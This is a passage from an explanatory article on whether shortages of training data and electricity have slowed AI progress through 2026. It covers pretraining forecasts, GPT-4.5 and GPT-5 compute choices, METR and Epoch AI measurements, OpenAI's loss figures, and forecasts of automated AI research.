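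On power, local restrictions have so far mostly moved projects elsewhere. An industry analyst told CNA that developers would probably build outside Ohio if its voters approved the limits. American data center capacity under construction grew by 48 percent between December 2025 and June 2026. But that growth came before the November votes, and the delay from having to move costs a developer far more than electricity does. According to National Law Review, early market commentary suggests that sites with approvals and power are already becoming more valuable.

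Regulation also makes it harder to get around the grid's limits. A developer that can't get enough power from the grid can build gas turbines, which require an air permit, or divide a training run among smaller sites, which requires more local approvals. Epoch AI's example of a 10-gigawatt run used 23 sites. Developers can offer to pay for the grid or supply their own power, which would address complaints about electricity bills. But an Ohio organiser told CNA that many residents would still object because they worry that the sites could give their children asthma.

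## Have these limits slowed progress so far?

Language models have improved faster since late 2024 than they did before, so shortages of data and electricity have not caused an overall slowdown. Pretraining alone has improved less steadily. OpenAI's pretrained models got only slightly better at predicting text between early 2023 and the end of 2025, then improved very quickly in 2026. The lull seems to have been due more to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper methods than to a lack of text or electricity.

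### Forecasts that pretraining would stall

In Patel's 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei named a lack of data as one practical reason why progress might stop. He said that, on a naive view, developers were "not that far from running out of data", but he guessed that this would not block progress because there were many other sources of data and many ways to generate more. When Patel interviewed him again three years later, he said the technology had advanced about as he had expected, give or take a year or two.

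Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, was more pessimistic. In late 2024 he told Reuters that the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, according to *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*. That December he told NeurIPS, a large AI conference, that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power was growing while the supply of data was not. He said there is only one internet, and compared its text to a fossil fuel that developers had used up. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he expected AI agents and synthetic data to come next.

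News reports from the same months seemed to support him. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* summarises articles in Bloomberg and The Information reporting that large training runs had disappointed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had promised a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024 and then stopped mentioning a date. SemiAnalysis, a research company, reported instead that the model had turned out well, but that Anthropic preferred to use it privately to generate synthetic data and to judge the answers of the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell a large model if it could transfer most of the ability to a small one.

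Fewer people predicted a slowdown from a lack of power. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, written before that model came out, predicted that rules on land use, limits on energy production and long building times would hold back the growth of computing, and that most further gains would then come from better software. Training runs did stop growing, as predicted, but this happened with GPT-5 itself and mainly for other reasons.

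It is too early to judge the most careful forecasts. Villalobos and colleagues expected training to use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, and that period has just begun. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected power to limit only training runs hundreds of times larger than Grok 4's. Most of the progress measured so far therefore came before either limit was expected to take full effect.

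### What GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 showed

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people took it as proof that scaling had hit a wall. The model used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, but Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI found it worse at programming than a smaller Claude model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. It also cost $150 per million output tokens, ten times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

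The disappointment did not mean that scaling had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 to estimate how much a tenfold increase in compute should improve a model. The eight ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months, so differences in training methods should matter little. GPT-4.5 did at least as well on benchmarks as this trend predicted, but by then reinforcement learning offered larger gains for less money.

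GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model to be trained with less compute than its predecessor, in this case GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new methods for training reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new methods let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

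OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but it did not. Epoch AI thinks this was because OpenAI lacked the time or chips for the necessary experiments, or because it lacked the post-training data. If it lacked the data, then a data shortage affected a leading model, GPT-5. That shortage would have been of graded tasks and similar material, though, and OpenAI could have eased it with money and a few more months.

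The chip shortage is easier to quantify. A run of 10^27 FLOP, which would have continued the earlier trend in training compute from one GPT model to the next, needs at least 200,000 GPUs of the kind available in 2025, according to You. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. It would have had to use around half of them for three months, while it also needed them for users and experiments. OpenAI had already split GPT-4.5's training across several clusters because no single cluster was large enough, its chief system architect said in a talk quoted by Lockwood.

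The pause was not limited to OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The largest runs were growing about fivefold a year, which over the same period would be

5^2.5 ≈ 56 times.

Text has also not run out partly because pretraining grew slowly during the pause. Under the compute-optimal rule, the text a run needs grows with the square root of its compute, so a run with three times the compute needs only 1.7 times as much text, while one with 56 times the compute needs 7.5 times as much. Developers who kept their runs small therefore had less reason to look for more text.

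Larger training runs have not always produced better models. xAI pretrained Grok 4 at an unusually large scale, but Transformer notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI's training methods were less advanced.

### Measured progress up to December 2026

The longest consistent record comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. It measures how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that a model can complete about half the time. Lee (2026) gives these results in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

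| Model | Release | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The task length doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain because it solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even at 5 hours, the doubling time since o1 would be less than five months.

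Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: METR's task lengths, a combined mathematics score and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into a single number. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, rose at a steady rate.

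Scores on benchmarks closer to paid work have risen too. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

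Models have also become much cheaper for a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, so a result that costs a dollar today should cost about 8 cents in a year. This helps developers who are short of power serve more users. It is weaker evidence of progress in the best models, because the cost of reaching an old score could keep falling even if no model reached a higher one.

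The most recent evidence of acceleration comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to the research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they saw no bottleneck to further acceleration.

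But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version of its report, so outsiders cannot check whether it covered text, graded tasks or electricity. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

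### How much of the gain came from pretraining

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures that isolate pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models before any post-training, measured on a fixed sample of code that they had not trained on. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, calls this measure log-perplexity. The table takes its losses from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* and converts them into the typical probability that a model gave to the right token.

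| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI would have needed five years to get from GPT-4's loss to 0.80 at the earlier rate, compared with about eight months at the later one.

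Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reached a similar conclusion about the whole industry in October 2025. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen that year from about 5 to 25 percent, largely without bigger training runs.

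Sutskever's forecast was therefore fairly accurate for the following year, when pretraining contributed little and the gains came from other methods. But his explanation was that data had stopped growing, which implied that pretraining would not recover, and it recovered in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the new figures as confirmation that pretraining had kept its value while reinforcement learning got most of the attention.

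The gains after pretraining are harder to divide between reinforcement learning and extra computation at the time of use, which lets a model write out a longer chain of reasoning or try several answers. Epoch AI notes that developers adopted both within a few months of each other, along with models that reason in writing. The two also depend on each other, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use the extra computation well.

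OpenAI's figures come from a small sample of the company's own code, so they are weak evidence of how well the models predict ordinary prose. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer covers the same code with 5 percent fewer tokens, for example, an equally good model would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. In that case, the models would have made some real progress during the period when the measured loss was flat. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve could be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

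According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the faster improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automated research. OpenAI has not said how much came from new or better data. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which would show whether the models improved because of larger training runs or better methods.

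Earlier progress in pretraining seems to have depended heavily on better data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares six years of improvements in model design with six years of improvements in open text collections. In 2019 the best-known open collection had about 9 billion tokens, taken from pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 such collections covered the whole web and used much better filters. In the article's small-scale experiments, the better data accounted for most of the gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be progress in data quality.

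If that is right, the quality of training data rose during the years when people expected it to fall. Developers were still getting better at selecting from a very large supply of text, so they did not have to use worse text. A real decline in data quality would therefore hurt progress, because it would reverse one of the main sources of past gains.

### Have fields with little data fallen behind?

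If data is a tight limit, models should improve more slowly in fields where public text is scarce or where no program can check the answers. Progress so far broadly fits this prediction. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study mainly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their training. Bengio and colleagues also found the most striking gains where answers are easy to check.

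Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches a similar conclusion using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff work with AI. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the ones models can complete are much shorter. Between June and October 2026, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than an extension of METR's chart would suggest. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic.

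The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against a strict version of the argument. Freelance clients do not usually supply an automatic test, and much of the work never appears online as a step-by-step record. Yet the top score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months, although the best agent still fails on most projects. Either skills learned on checkable tasks must carry over to some other work, or developers must have found ways to train on that work directly.

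None of these comparisons can separate a lack of data from a lack of automatic checks, because programming has plenty of both text and tests. Models have advanced very quickly in mathematics, which makes up a small part of the web but has answers that a computer can often check. This suggests that checking matters more than the amount of text. However, progress did not speed up on the unusual machine-learning problems in Epoch AI's fourth measure, even though a program scores those too. But models got only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. Epoch AI also had just a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

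### Why fast progress can hide a limit

A limit slows progress if models would have improved faster without it, and the overall pace cannot settle that. Progress depends on both the amount of computation and how well developers use it:

total growth = growth in compute × growth in efficiency.

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold. A power shortage then cuts compute growth to threefold, while better training methods raise efficiency growth to sixfold. Effective compute now grows 18-fold a year, so progress has sped up, but without the shortage effective compute would have grown 30-fold.

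A shortage usually slows progress less than this calculation implies, because developers respond to it. A laboratory that cannot enlarge its pretraining runs moves researchers and chips to post-training, and some of the extra gains in efficiency would not have happened without the shortage. OpenAI's choice with GPT-5 is an example. Its researchers might have taken longer to develop reasoning models if they had been able to train a 10^27 FLOP model in 2024.

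The effect of a shortage can also be delayed. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicts that AI progress will slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth does. A shortage of power or text that began in 2026 might therefore not show up in benchmark results until 2028 or 2029.

Some of the substitutes work only for a time. According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, developers in 2025 could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1 percent of pretraining compute to match it in eight months. Tripling post-training compute would then double total training compute, whereas at the start it adds only 2 percent. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to get gains from so little extra compute for little more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would need a larger training run than GPT-4.5.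 The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 is consistent with this, but OpenAI has not published the compute behind it.

### How current forecasts treat the limits

The shortest forecasts leave little time for a shortage of data or electricity to slow progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their group, the AI Futures Project, changed its forecast mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance that, by November 2026, AI would speed up progress as much as METR's estimates imply.

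Several of its methods extend recent trends, for example in the share of Anthropic's research that AI already does. These methods account for a shortage only if it has already begun to slow the trend. If text or power first became scarce in 2027, their predicted dates would be too early.

The same group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that measured progress in 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. They expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly in the following years, which would delay further advances unless automated research made up for it.

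An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI's abilities caused by AI improving AI. One objection is that models would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought looked for the strongest bottlenecks of this kind and concluded that they would slow such an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

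Bengio and colleagues, who lead the International AI Safety Report, thought in October 2025 that models' abilities were more likely to keep improving than to level off. They reasoned that the year's gains had come from cleverer methods, and they expected developers to discover more.

Forecasters who expect a slowdown mostly attribute it to limits on money and chips. In May 2025, Redwood Research expected growth in compute to slow by around 2029, because investors would reach their limit or chip factories would run out of capacity. It estimated that AI chips already took up about 15 percent of that capacity. Fewer than three doublings would bring the share to 100 percent, and further growth would then depend on new factories and better chips.

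These dates make the forecasts very sensitive to what happens in 2027. Training is expected to use up the public text around 2028, and growth in compute is expected to slow around 2029. If AI takes over most AI research by 2027, it will do so before either limit arrives. Otherwise, the two limits will arrive within about a year of each other, and the slowdown in compute would begin to hold back the models in 2031 or 2032, given the delay that Redwood Research expects.
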